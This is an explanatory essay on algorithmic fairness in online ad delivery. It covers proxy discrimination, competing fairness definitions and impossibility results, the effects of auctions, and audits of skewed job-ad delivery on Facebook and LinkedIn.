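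The training examples also need labels, which record what happened in each past case. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explains that if an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a model trained on its decisions will learn to reject them too. Deleting the applicants' sex would not help, because the data would still include the college's name and the labels would still mark the rejections as correct.

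For ads, the label is usually whether someone clicked, so the prejudice can come from the public. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* cites Sweeney's suggested explanation of the arrest ads, that Google's software reproduces people's prejudice by catering to their preferences. A recruitment site that suggests candidates could do the same if its software learned which kinds of people employers tended to ignore.

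Unrepresentative data can also cause skew. If a company employs few older people, and those who do well have different backgrounds from their younger colleagues, a model may never learn that those backgrounds predict success. Removing age from the data could make this worse by making it harder for the model to learn that the same qualification means something different for a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old. In advertising, the shortage of data can perpetuate itself, because a platform that rarely shows women ads for lumber jobs collects little evidence about which women would respond.

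The features (the recorded facts about each person) can also be too crude. Many employers rely on a university's reputation because it is easy to check, although it is a weak indicator of an applicant's skills. As a result, they overlook capable people from groups that are less likely to attend prestigious universities. More data could help here. Barocas and Selbst note that some recruitment tools have made workforces more diverse by finding evidence of skill that employers had missed.

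Better data do not solve every problem, however. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that are "not good enough", which make errors because data are mislabelled or missing, from models that are "too good". A model of the second kind is very accurate but can still disadvantage a group if the quality it predicts is unevenly distributed across groups. Proxies are a problem of this second kind. For example, the company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of which employees would soon leave. Evolv dropped this input because residential segregation links distance to race, but other companies continued to use it.

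### What counts as proxy discrimination

People who call an input a proxy may mean different things. Tschantz distinguishes the claim that ZIP code is a proxy for race, which may mean only that the two are correlated, from the claim that a credit model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race. Correlation alone is too broad a test, because with enough data an auditor could find some link between a protected trait and almost any input.

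In its oldest sense, a proxy is a deliberate stand-in for a protected attribute. After American laws banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many firms refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, because this let them exclude Black customers without mentioning race. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to age in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a case about a worker dismissed shortly before he qualified for a pension. The court held that years of service and age are distinct, though correlated, but that the employer would be discriminating by age if it had targeted workers by pension status because it assumed they were older.

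By this definition, using the football page to predict clicks is proxy discrimination only if someone included the page to keep women from seeing the ad. It does not count if engineers gave the model all the data they had, no matter how few women see the ad.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that proxy discrimination need not be intentional. They define it as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does. A company may know that an input works without knowing that it works because it correlates with a protected trait.

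A life insurer's model might charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of those cancers, so the model would be using membership as a proxy for genetic risk and probably not for race, even though most of those who pay more may be Black. Membership would stop predicting claims if the insurer added genetic risk to the model, but would predict them as well as before if it added race instead.

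The same test applies to a click predictor. Suppose that half of men and a quarter of women have taken an engineering course, and that those people click on a certain job ad 3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for everyone else. Men then click 2 per cent of the time on average and women 1.5 per cent, as before. Following the football page is related to taking the course only because men are more likely to do both.

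| | Follows football page | Does not follow it | Took the course | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's click rate | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Women's click rate | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's click rate | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3% | 1% |

Across all users, both inputs predict clicks. But among men alone, or women alone, followers of the football page are no more likely to click than anyone else. Following the page predicts clicks only because it is correlated with sex, so a model's use of it to women's disadvantage is proxy discrimination by Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The course predicts clicks equally well within each sex, so it is not a proxy for sex.

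In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues search a model for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected trait and also influences the output. For example, a lender's model that favours one mostly white area and one mostly Black area might use postcodes without using them as a proxy for race. The postcodes could reveal an applicant's race, but the rule the model derives from them does not separate applicants by race.

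Datta and colleagues measure association on a scale from 0, where the trait and the result of a calculation are unrelated, to 1, where each can be worked out exactly from the other. One of the 60 per cent signals scores about 0.015, and a majority vote of a hundred scores about 0.74. Their measure of influence is the chance that the output would change if the calculation's result were replaced with that of another randomly chosen person. A click predictor that combined the hundred signals into one such vote, and relied heavily on it, would therefore be using a proxy for sex even though no single input is strongly associated with sex.

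The method can also find proxies that outcomes alone would not reveal. For example, a lender might sort applicants by race and then hide this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan. Offers would no longer be associated with race, but the code would still sort applicants by race.

Datta and colleagues do not treat every proxy as discrimination, so people still have to decide whether each use is acceptable, for example because a business needs it. Suppose a shop selling women's clothes advertises for staff, and the model relies on whether users buy such clothes. The method could flag this information because it may be strongly associated with sex and have a strong influence on the model's output. It would pass Prince and Schwarcz's test if, within each sex, buyers were more likely than non-buyers to click on the ad, and if controlling for sex did not change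 how well buying predicted clicks.

The method requires access to the model's code and to data on users' protected traits, which outside auditors of Facebook do not have. Datta and colleagues also warn that it can miss many calculations that each have a weak influence but together have a strong one. Proxies may be most likely to arise this way in a very large click predictor.

Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination has no single clear definition and is better understood as a group of related concerns. For ad delivery, Prince and Schwarcz's definition seems the most useful, because it explains why a model with no record of sex would still sort people by sex. Datta and colleagues offer a way to find where in the model that happens.

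### Inputs with predictive value of their own

A platform could defend an input such as the engineering course against the charge of proxy discrimination by saying that it predicts clicks in its own right, and this is a good defence. Recording the course even makes the model less dependent on proxies, because the football page no longer improves its predictions once the data include who has taken the course. Prince and Schwarcz accept that more detailed data can reduce proxy discrimination when a protected trait merely stands in for something measurable. They expect proxy discrimination to persist when nothing else in the data captures the trait's predictive power more directly. For example, a model that is not allowed to use genetic test results and family history might use television habits, spending and location instead.

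Removing gender from the model's inputs does not remove the skew. With the course as its only input, the model predicts 3 per cent for people who took it and 1 per cent for everyone else. The job ad wins the auctions for the first group and loses them for the second, so half of men and a quarter of women see it, and two-thirds of its audience is male. This is still a disparate impact and would need a different justification.

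Many inputs are also harder to classify than the course. American insurers use credit history to set premiums because it predicts claims. This may be because people with low incomes are more likely to claim for small losses, which would make credit history a proxy for income. It may also be because people who are careful with money drive carefully, and Prince and Schwarcz think much of the evidence favours this explanation. Both explanations can apply to the same input, and Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers an input even when its link to a protected trait explains only part of its usefulness.

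Some threshold is therefore needed, but Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track a protected group before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use anyway. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, an American law article, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on permissible "proxy power". A cap on individual inputs would have the same weakness as the proposed housing rule, because each of the hundred weak signals could fall below it.

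Predictive value is also an easy standard to meet. Data mining finds correlations, so a company can nearly always show that an input it uses predicts something. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst warn that American employment law might accept models because they are predictive, even when the correlations reflect past prejudice. Predicting clicks is a particularly weak defence. The engineering course may predict clicks well, but if a college once discouraged women from taking it, the model will repeat that exclusion when it delivers job ads.

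Controlling for race raises a further difficulty. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that race cannot be neatly separated from its proxies, because officials have long used those proxies to decide what race someone is. When Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, sought American citizenship in the 1920s, the courts considered his caste, ancestry and birthplace to decide whether he was white. On this view, a statistician who removes the "racial" part of an input has already made a political choice about what race consists of. Controlling for recorded race can still reveal a great deal, but the result depends on how the records define race.

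A platform also cannot check whether the football page predicts clicks among women unless it knows, or can estimate, which users are women. If it follows unawareness so strictly that it keeps no such information even for testing, it cannot find out whether its model has reconstructed users' sex.

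## Which definition of fairness fits ad delivery?

People can agree on how skewed an ad's audience was and still disagree about whether the platform treated anyone unfairly. Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of fairness, mostly with loans, bail or hiring in mind, and the same delivery can satisfy one and violate another. For opportunity ads, the main choice is between giving each group an equal share of the ad's views and giving equally interested or qualified people an equal chance of seeing it. Equal chances are the better standard when someone can measure interest or qualification without the platform's click data. When nobody can, which is often the case, equal shares are a reasonable fallback.

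Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see a job ad, and the budget covers showing it once to 300 people. The job interests 200 of the men and 100 of the women, and we assume for now that the platform knows exactly who they are.

### Equal shares for each group

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires men and women to have the same chance of seeing the ad:

P(sees ad | woman) = P(sees ad | man)

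P means probability, and the bar means "given that the person is". If the platform shows the ad to exactly the 300 interested people, 20 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women see it, which violates statistical parity.

The four-fifths ratio, a rule of thumb from American employment law, allows some difference between the groups:

P(sees ad | less-served group) ÷ P(sees ad | better-served group) ≥ 0.8

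Showing the ad to exactly the people who are interested gives a ratio of 0.5, so it fails this test too. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that both sides in a disparate impact case usually present figures of this kind, but that no single measure decides the case.

A ratio suits ads better than a difference, because most eligible people never see a given ad. If 0.2 per cent of men and 0.1 per cent of women see one, the difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, but men are twice as likely to see it. In a very small campaign, though, chance alone can push the ratio below 0.8.

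To achieve statistical parity, the platform could show the ad to 150 men and 150 women, starting with those who are interested. All 100 interested women and 50 uninterested women would see it, but 50 interested men would not.

The best argument for statistical parity is that nobody has to determine who is interested, which matters if women are less interested in a job because employers have long excluded them from it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to employment and university admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required. Statistical parity also deals with proxies. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, point out that under this definition, learning that someone saw the ad tells you nothing about their group. A model could still combine a hundred weak signals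 of sex, but it could not use them to send the ad mostly to men.

The main objection to statistical parity is that it ignores which members of each group see the ad. Hardt, Price and Srebro note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a decision-maker could choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still satisfy parity. In the example, the platform could show the ad to 150 interested men and 150 uninterested women. Dwork and colleagues warn that someone might do this deliberately. If none of those women applied, the employer could cite the lack of applications as a reason to stop advertising to women.

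Hardt and colleagues also object that statistical parity rules out perfectly accurate decisions whenever the groups differ. In the example, parity prevents the platform from showing the ad to everyone who wants it and no one else. This objection is stronger for loans, where a borrower who cannot repay is worse off, than for job ads, where an uninterested person can scroll past.

### Equal chances for interested people

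Conditional parity compares only people who are alike in some relevant respect, z, such as having the same qualification:

P(sees ad | woman with z) = P(sees ad | man with z)

Equal opportunity, the version that Hardt and colleagues proposed, applies this only to people with the desired trait. If that trait is interest in the job, the condition becomes:

P(sees ad | interested woman) = P(sees ad | interested man)

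They also define a stricter version, equalised odds, under which uninterested men and women must also have equal chances of seeing the ad. Showing the ad to every interested person and nobody else satisfies both definitions. Showing it to 150 men and 150 women, choosing interested people first, violates equal opportunity because the ad reaches all the interested women but only 75 per cent of the interested men.

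| How the platform chooses 300 people | Men / women who see the ad | Women-to-men ratio | Interested men reached | Interested women reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the interested people | 200 / 100 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Just enough to pass four-fifths, interested first | 166 / 134 | 0.81 | 83% | 100% |
| Statistical parity, interested first | 150 / 150 | 1.00 | 75% | 100% |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | 150 / 150 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
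| A lottery among all 2,000 | 150 / 150 | 1.00 | 15% | 15% |

The platform can satisfy both statistical parity and equal opportunity only by hiding the ad from 25 interested women and showing it to 25 additional uninterested women instead. No man gains from this change, which is an example of levelling down, where a gap is reduced by giving the better-served people less without giving anyone else more. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) likewise identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

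If the ad must reach equal numbers of men and women and also satisfy equalised odds, only the lottery remains. Equalised odds requires the share of interested people who see the ad, t, to be the same for men and women, and likewise the share of uninterested people, f. Then 200t + 800f men and 100t + 900f women see it. These totals are equal only if t equals f, so being interested makes no difference to whether someone sees the ad. The lottery reaches just 45 interested people on average.

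Equal opportunity is attractive partly because a platform can satisfy it by predicting well. Hardt and colleagues argue that it also shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. If a platform recognises nearly all interested men but only half of interested women, it has to show the ad to more people who turn out to be uninterested, or withhold it from men who would respond. Both options waste money, which gives the platform a reason to collect better data about women.

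It is hard to know who is interested, because only people who saw the ad can click on it. Ads can also change people's interests. Baumann's thesis classifies feedback loops, including one in which a system's recommendations change the people who receive them, for example by shifting their political opinions. If women lose interest in engineering partly because they never see engineering jobs, a platform could satisfy equal opportunity while the number of interested women keeps falling.

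Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes, which people might judge very differently, can produce the same statistics on group, outcome and prediction, so better statistics would not necessarily reveal the cause. In the example, the number of interested women, 100, could be the result of free choice or of decades of exclusion, and equal opportunity treats both cases alike.

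For job ads, it is safer to condition on qualification than on interest, because qualification does not depend on what the platform has previously shown people. Auditors can also use it by comparing ads for jobs with the same requirements. But qualifications can reflect past exclusion too, as when a college discouraged women from taking an engineering course.

### Accurate predictions

Real platforms do not know who is interested and must rely on predictions. A model is calibrated if its predictions are right on average in each group, at every score s:

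P(interested | woman with score s) = P(interested | man with score s) = s

Under calibration, if a model gives a group of women a 5 per cent chance of clicking, 5 per cent of them should click. A model that underestimated every woman's chance of clicking by a quarter would fail this test. Calibration is therefore a good way to detect errors that keep ads from women. Advertisers also want it because they base their bids on these predictions.

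It is a weak definition of fair delivery, however. Suppose the platform's model can sort the 2,000 people into only two levels:

| Predicted chance of interest | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300, of whom 165 are interested | 100, of whom 55 are interested |
| 5% | 700, of whom 35 are interested | 900, of whom 45 are interested |

This model is calibrated for both sexes. It gives 400 people the higher score, but only 300 can see the ad. If the platform chooses among the 400 by lottery, about 225 men and 75 women see the ad, a women-to-men ratio of 0.33. The ad reaches about 62 per cent of interested men but only 41 per cent of interested women, because the model gives the higher score to a smaller share of interested women.

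### What the impossibility results rule out

Could a better model avoid this problem? *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the trait, and equal average scores across groups for people who lack it. For a football ad, the second condition requires women who want to see the ad to score as highly on average as men who want to see it. The example fails this condition, because interested men average about 46 per cent and interested women about 33 per cent. It also fails the third, because uninterested men score higher on average than uninterested women.

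Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the trait is equally common in both. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Chouldechova reached a similar result while studying COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In her data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Her result follows from an equation, which for ads becomes:

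Share of uninterested people who see the ad = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × share of interested people who see the ad

Here b is the group's base rate of interest, and v is the share of the group's viewers who are interested. If v is the same for men and women but b differs, the ad cannot reach the same share of interested men as interested women and also the same share of uninterested men as uninterested women, unless every viewer is interested and the ad therefore reaches no uninterested people in either group.

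This conflict is less serious for ads than for criminal justice. A person whom a court wrongly labels high-risk may go to jail, whereas an uninterested person who sees a job ad loses a few seconds. A platform can therefore let the share of uninterested people who see the ad differ between men and women. In the two-level example, it could show the ad to all 100 high-scoring women and 200 of the 300 high-scoring men. In each group, 55 per cent of viewers would then be interested, and 55 per cent of interested people would see the ad. About 11 per cent of uninterested men would see it, compared with 5 per cent of uninterested women.

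With this choice, the advertiser satisfies equal opportunity and still reaches 165 interested people, the same number as with the lottery among high scorers. But a man with a score of 55 per cent has a two-in-three chance of seeing the ad, while a woman with the same score is certain to see it. The women-to-men ratio is still 0.5, so neither impossibility result removes the need to choose between equal shares and equal opportunity.

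In other ways, an auction is harder to make fair than a set of scores. Neither of Kleinberg and colleagues' exceptions guarantees equal delivery. Even with perfect predictions, interested women would miss the job ad whenever a cosmetics firm outbid the employer for their attention. Equal base rates would not be enough either. Suppose 10 per cent of both men and women are interested, but the platform has much better data on men. It gives 100 men a score of 55 per cent, the other 900 men 5 per cent, and every woman 10 per cent. These scores are calibrated, but if the budget covers only 100 people, only men will see the ad.

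*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes this as a general problem with ranking people by predicted risk. Groups whose risk is harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so fewer of their members reach the top of the list.

The platform must also choose while people are still arriving. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that a system cannot always select a fixed number of people fairly if it does not know how many will come and they may arrive in any order. This result is a worst case, since a platform can estimate its daily traffic, but it shows that fair scores are not enough when space is limited.

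### Similar people, similar chances

Equal rates for groups can conceal unfair treatment of particular people. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, under which the chances of any two people, x and y, may differ only as much as the people themselves do:

|P(x sees ad) − P(y sees ad)| ≤ d(x, y)

The distance d measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 (alike) to 1 (completely different). Suppose d is 0 when both people are interested or both are uninterested, and 1 when only one of them is interested. Showing the ad to exactly the interested people is then individually fair. Showing it to 150 women and 150 men is not, because an interested woman is certain to see it, while an interested man has at most a 75 per cent chance if the platform draws lots among the interested men.

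Dwork and colleagues also calculate the largest gap between groups that individual fairness allows. It equals the smallest total change that would make one group resemble the other, divided by the number of people in that group. To match the men, 100 of the 1,000 women would have to become interested, each moving a distance of 1, so the maximum gap is 10 percentage points. If the distance between interested and uninterested people were only 0.5, the maximum would be 5 points, so whoever sets the distances decides how much skew is acceptable.

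For this reason, Dwork and colleagues want the measure of distance to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or civil-rights organisation might provide it. The measure could also account for unequal opportunities. For example, some American colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants, which in effect treats them as similar to applicants with higher scores.

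One of their examples shows how the measure can allow discrimination if it reflects existing inequality. Suppose a lender shows one loan ad to people with high credit scores and another, with worse terms, to people with low scores, who include almost all members of a minority. This can be individually fair, since people with similar scores see the same ad. But the lender could replace the second ad with an insulting message and drive away nearly all its minority customers while keeping most of the others. Requiring statistical parity as well would prevent this, but would also force the lender to give almost everyone the same chance of seeing each ad, regardless of credit score.

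Individual fairness matches what many people mean by fair treatment. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), participants mostly defined fairness this way when discussing software that recommends job candidates. The researchers combined their answers and proposed that all qualified candidates for a job should be equally likely to come to a recruiter's attention. This is a good principle for job ads too, but a platform cannot apply it until someone decides who counts as qualified.

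### Would anyone prefer another person's ads?

Individual fairness can also prevent people from getting what they want. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, imagine three equally qualified students at a careers fair, each hoping for an interview with a different employer. Individual fairness requires the students to have the same chance of an interview with each employer, so the organiser can't simply give all three their first choice.

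Envy-freeness, an older idea from economics, allows this. It requires that nobody would rather have someone else's outcome:

Value to x of x's own ads ≥ value to x of y's ads

Showing the job ad to exactly the interested people is envy-free if nobody else wants to see it. The 150–150 split causes envy, because 50 interested men would rather have the ads that the women received. But envy-freeness can be too strict. If a fourth student with much lower marks wants the same interview as one of the first three, the organiser cannot give it to the better-qualified student without causing envy.

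Kim and colleagues combine the two ideas. Under their definition, two people's ads may differ more than individual fairness allows if each person likes their own ads at least as much as some individually fair alternative. For example, a parent who is qualified for a technology job may prefer to see an ad for children's toys. Individual fairness, applied separately to each ad, would require the parent to see the job ad as often as an equally qualified person without children. Their definition allows the parent to see the toy ad instead.

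Users can benefit greatly from seeing ads that match their preferences. Suppose each of ten ads is the favourite of a tenth of users and worthless to everyone else. If the measure of distance treats all users as alike, individual fairness requires that everyone have the same chance of seeing each ad, so users get on average only a tenth of the benefit they would get from seeing their favourites.

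Kim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to statistical parity. Suppose 200 men and 100 women, all interested, see the job ad. Statistical parity would require another 100 women to see it. If those women would rather not see it, or do not mind either way, the unequal delivery satisfies the preference-informed version of statistical parity.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, apply preferences to whole groups and would let outcomes differ as long as every group receives at least as many benefits as it would under parity. A loan scheme that can expand has some room for such differences. But if seeing the ad is the benefit and the budget covers exactly 300 people, men and women must each receive at least 150 showings, which is statistical parity again.

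Preferences are a good guide for showing ads for shampoo or toys, but a less reliable one for opportunity ads. A woman who has never heard of a well-paid trade will not envy the men who see ads for it. Kim and colleagues assume that the platform knows what people want, but acknowledge that its estimates may be less accurate for minorities. They also note that some legal ideas of equal treatment may require going against people's preferences.

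A platform could use different standards for different decisions. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) combines envy-freeness in the choice between categories, such as jobs and credit, with similar treatment of similar people inside each category. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, build on this by letting users select a few categories that matter to them. A parent could then choose to see fewer job ads, but that choice would not justify showing the parent worse ones.

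### Choosing a baseline

The size and even the direction of a skew can depend on the baseline. Suppose again that 200 men and 100 women see a job ad, so that women make up a third of its audience. The baselines in this table are invented:

| Baseline | Women's share of baseline | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | 50% | 17 points towards men |
| All ads recently shown to eligible users | 55% | 22 points towards men |
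| Adults in the city | 52% | 19 points towards men |
| People interested in the job | 33% | None |
| People qualified for the job | 25% | 8 points towards women |

Eligible users are the natural baseline for judging the platform's own choices, but this baseline can hide exclusion that happened before delivery. If an employer targets only previous visitors to its website, and 90 per cent of them are men, the platform can deliver the ad to an audience that is 90 per cent male without any skew relative to eligible users. Comparing the audience with the city's adults would reveal the imbalance, but not whether the employer or the platform had caused it.

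The second baseline in the table gives more weight to people who spend a lot of time on the platform. Imana and colleagues explain that Meta's settlement with the US government uses a baseline of this kind, which counts all the ads that eligible users received in the previous 30 days. It accounts for how many ads each group can realistically see. But if one group uses the platform less, delivery can count as fair under this baseline even though members of that group see fewer housing ads.

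Even a balanced list may not produce a balanced baseline. When Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of men and women and of Black and white voters, they estimated the actual baseline at 45 per cent male and 42 per cent Black. They attribute the imbalance to differences in how often Facebook could match people on the lists to accounts.

Qualified people are the most relevant baseline for a job that requires a licence or degree. But a platform rarely knows who is qualified, and many jobs provide training. An employer trying to recruit women into a trade would defeat its purpose by using the trade's current workforce as the baseline.

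### Repeated showings and similar ads

The formulas above count each person once, so they measure reach. If they counted impressions, they would use the average number of times each person sees the ad instead of the chance of seeing it. Reach is usually the better measure for opportunity ads, because people learn that a job exists the first time they see the ad, and a tenth showing adds much less.

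Seeing an ad repeatedly can even do harm. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, give the example of ads with broad checklists of symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which may lead people who see them often to misdiagnose themselves. They argue that equal exposure cannot make fair either these ads or an ad that repeats a stereotype about which sex understands technology. This is a good reason to regulate what ads contain, but unequal access to useful ads remains just as important.

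Someone looking for work may need only one suitable job, so what matters could be whether they see at least one ad of that kind. Dwork and Ilvento call this OR fairness. If a person sees each of n similar ads with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(sees at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose every ad reaches 20 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. After ten ads, 89 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women have seen at least one, so the gap has grown from 10 to 24 percentage points. After 20 ads, the figures are 99 and 88 per cent, and the women-to-men ratio passes the four-fifths test. A skew that seems serious for one ad may therefore matter little across a large market.

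But a platform's choices are not independent. If the same model chooses the audience for every ad, it may keep choosing the same 10 per cent of women. The other 90 per cent would then see none of the ads, however many employers advertised.

Parity for each ad also does not guarantee parity across several. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of seeing each ad. In another group, half the people have a 50 per cent chance and half are certain to see it, so the average is also 75 per cent. After two ads, about 94 per cent of the first group and 88 per cent of the second have seen at least one.

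Combining all ads of one kind can also hide differences in who sees them. If lumber ads go to men and cashier ads go to women, both groups may still see the same number of job ads overall. Auditors should therefore combine ads only when the jobs are close substitutes, with similar pay and requirements.

### When fair advertisers compete

All these definitions can apply to a single advertiser's choices, but in an auction, who sees an ad also depends on other advertisers. Dwork and Ilvento prove that two advertisers can each treat people fairly and still produce unfair delivery when they compete for the same slot.

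Suppose an employer bids for 80 per cent of qualified men and 80 per cent of qualified women, chosen at random. A firm selling household goods bids for 20 per cent of these men and 60 per cent of these women, because the women are more likely to buy. It offers more money, so it wins whenever both bid. The job ad reaches only people for whom the employer bids and the other firm does not:

| | Men | Women |
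|---|---|---|
| Employer bids | 80% | 80% |
| Household-goods firm bids | 20% | 60% |
| Job ad appears | 80% × 80% = 64% | 80% × 40% = 32% |

Neither firm has done anything obviously unfair, since the employer treats equally qualified people alike and the other firm responds to a real difference in shopping habits. Yet a qualified woman is half as likely as a qualified man to see the job ad. Lambrecht and Tucker also attribute the STEM careers ad's smaller female audience to this kind of competition. The theorem shows that for any two kinds of ad with different standards of similarity, some fair bidding strategies produce unfair delivery, and no rule for choosing between competing bids can prevent this in every case. It does not imply that competition always makes delivery unfair.

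Checking each advertiser separately, or the accuracy of each prediction, therefore cannot establish that delivery is fair. Equal bids are not enough either. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) distinguishes parity in bids from parity in outcomes. In its simulations, requiring both produced a more representative audience than equal bids alone, but significantly reduced the campaign's value to the advertiser. Aiming only for parity in outcomes reduced that value less.

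Dwork and Ilvento's simple solution is to choose an advertiser by lottery before looking at its bid. If each firm has an equal chance of being chosen, the job ad appears to 40 per cent of qualified men and 40 per cent of qualified women. But the chosen firm often does not want the person, so the share of empty slots rises from 16 to 50 per cent for men and from 8 to 30 per cent for women. Kim and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no individually fair method can do better than such a lottery. This is a strong argument against applying individual fairness separately to every ad, and Chawla and Jagadeesan construct cases in which doing so leaves every user worse off.

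Restoring parity between men and women can also exclude a smaller group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and 25 of the women are new mothers, for whom the household-goods firm always outbids the employer. The job ad reaches 60 of the men, 45 of the other 75 women and none of the mothers. If the employer raises its bids for women until 60 of them see the ad, the figures for men and women match, but all 60 women may come from the 75 who aren't new mothers.

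Dwork and Ilvento point out that fairness checks for smaller groups might not detect this. The household-goods firm can legitimately target new mothers, but an employer's data are unlikely to include parental status, which may be illegal to collect.

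## Can relevance or qualification justify a skew?

A platform accused of showing a job ad mostly to men can reply that it chose the people most likely to want the job or be able to do it. When The Intercept, an American news site, asked Facebook about skewed job ads, a spokesman said its system tried to show people "ads they will be most interested in". Timmaraju and colleagues similarly write that personalised advertising is "often very effective at providing relevant content".

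Some skews are clearly reasonable. But audits of job and college ads suggest that Facebook's skews went further than qualifications could explain, and predicted clicks are a poor guide to who would benefit from an ad.

### The case for relevance

The defence is strongest when a job requires a qualification that more women than men hold, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital needs licensed nurses and can pay for 1,000 showings of its ad. The town has 1,000 licensed nurses, and 900 of them are women. If the platform shows the ad once to each nurse, 90 per cent of the audience is female. This satisfies conditional parity, because male and female nurses have the same chance of seeing the ad.

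Equal shares would require the platform to show the ad to 500 men, at least 400 of whom could not take the job, while 400 female nurses would miss it. The hospital would reach 600 nurses for the price of 1,000, so each nurse would cost two-thirds more to reach.

A similar argument applies to interest. An employer with $50 to spend has good reason not to pay to show its ad to people who will ignore it, and users would rather see ads they care about. Past behaviour helps predict which users will be interested. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) found that, in its data, people who had clicked on more ads were more likely to click on the next one.

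Equal shares could also be expensive for platforms. Baumann simulated an ad system and found that, in many realistic scenarios, statistical parity would cost the platform much more than equality of opportunity, which gives interested men and interested women the same chance of seeing an ad. This is a good argument against requiring equal shares for every ad, but it does not justify giving interested women a worse chance than interested men, since the cheaper standard forbids that too.

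The early audits could not fully rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation for skewed delivery. Ali and colleagues compared ads for lumber workers with ads for supermarket cashiers, and Facebook could have replied that more men had the skills for lumber work. American employment law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, so a platform might also use this defence in court.

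### Two employers, one kind of job

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an audit to rule out differences in qualification as the explanation for a skew. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that had similar requirements, but in each pair one employer or industry had many more women than the other.

| Job | Workforce with fewer women | Workforce with more women |
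|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, a pizza chain (2% of drivers) | Instacart, a grocery delivery service (more than 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

Comparing the two ads works even though nobody outside Facebook knows what share of the qualified people online that day were women. Suppose it was 40 per cent for delivery drivers. That share was the same for both ads, because they ran at the same time, had the same eligible audience and required the same skills. If Facebook considered only qualifications, each ad's audience should have been about 40 per cent female. If the Instacart ad's audience was 50 per cent female and the Domino's ad's was 35 per cent, qualifications could not explain the gap, whatever the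 true share was.

The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using lists of North Carolina voters with roughly equal numbers of men and women. They wrote neutral text and used pictures of company logos or offices, so that no face or slogan would attract one sex more than the other. Each ad had a budget of $50. They first chose the conversion goal, with which the platform looks for people likely to act on the ad, for example by applying. They then repeated the Facebook tests with the reach goal.

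They tested each pair on three separate audiences. The table shows how many of the three tests found a statistically significant difference between the two ads:

| Job | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With the conversion goal, Facebook's skews all ran in the same direction as those in the existing workforces. For example, women made up a larger share of the audience for the Instacart ad than for the Domino's ad, and a larger share for the Netflix ad than for the Nvidia ad. Chance is very unlikely to explain these skews. For the sales jobs, the test statistic on Facebook was 11 or more, where anything above 1.96 was significant.

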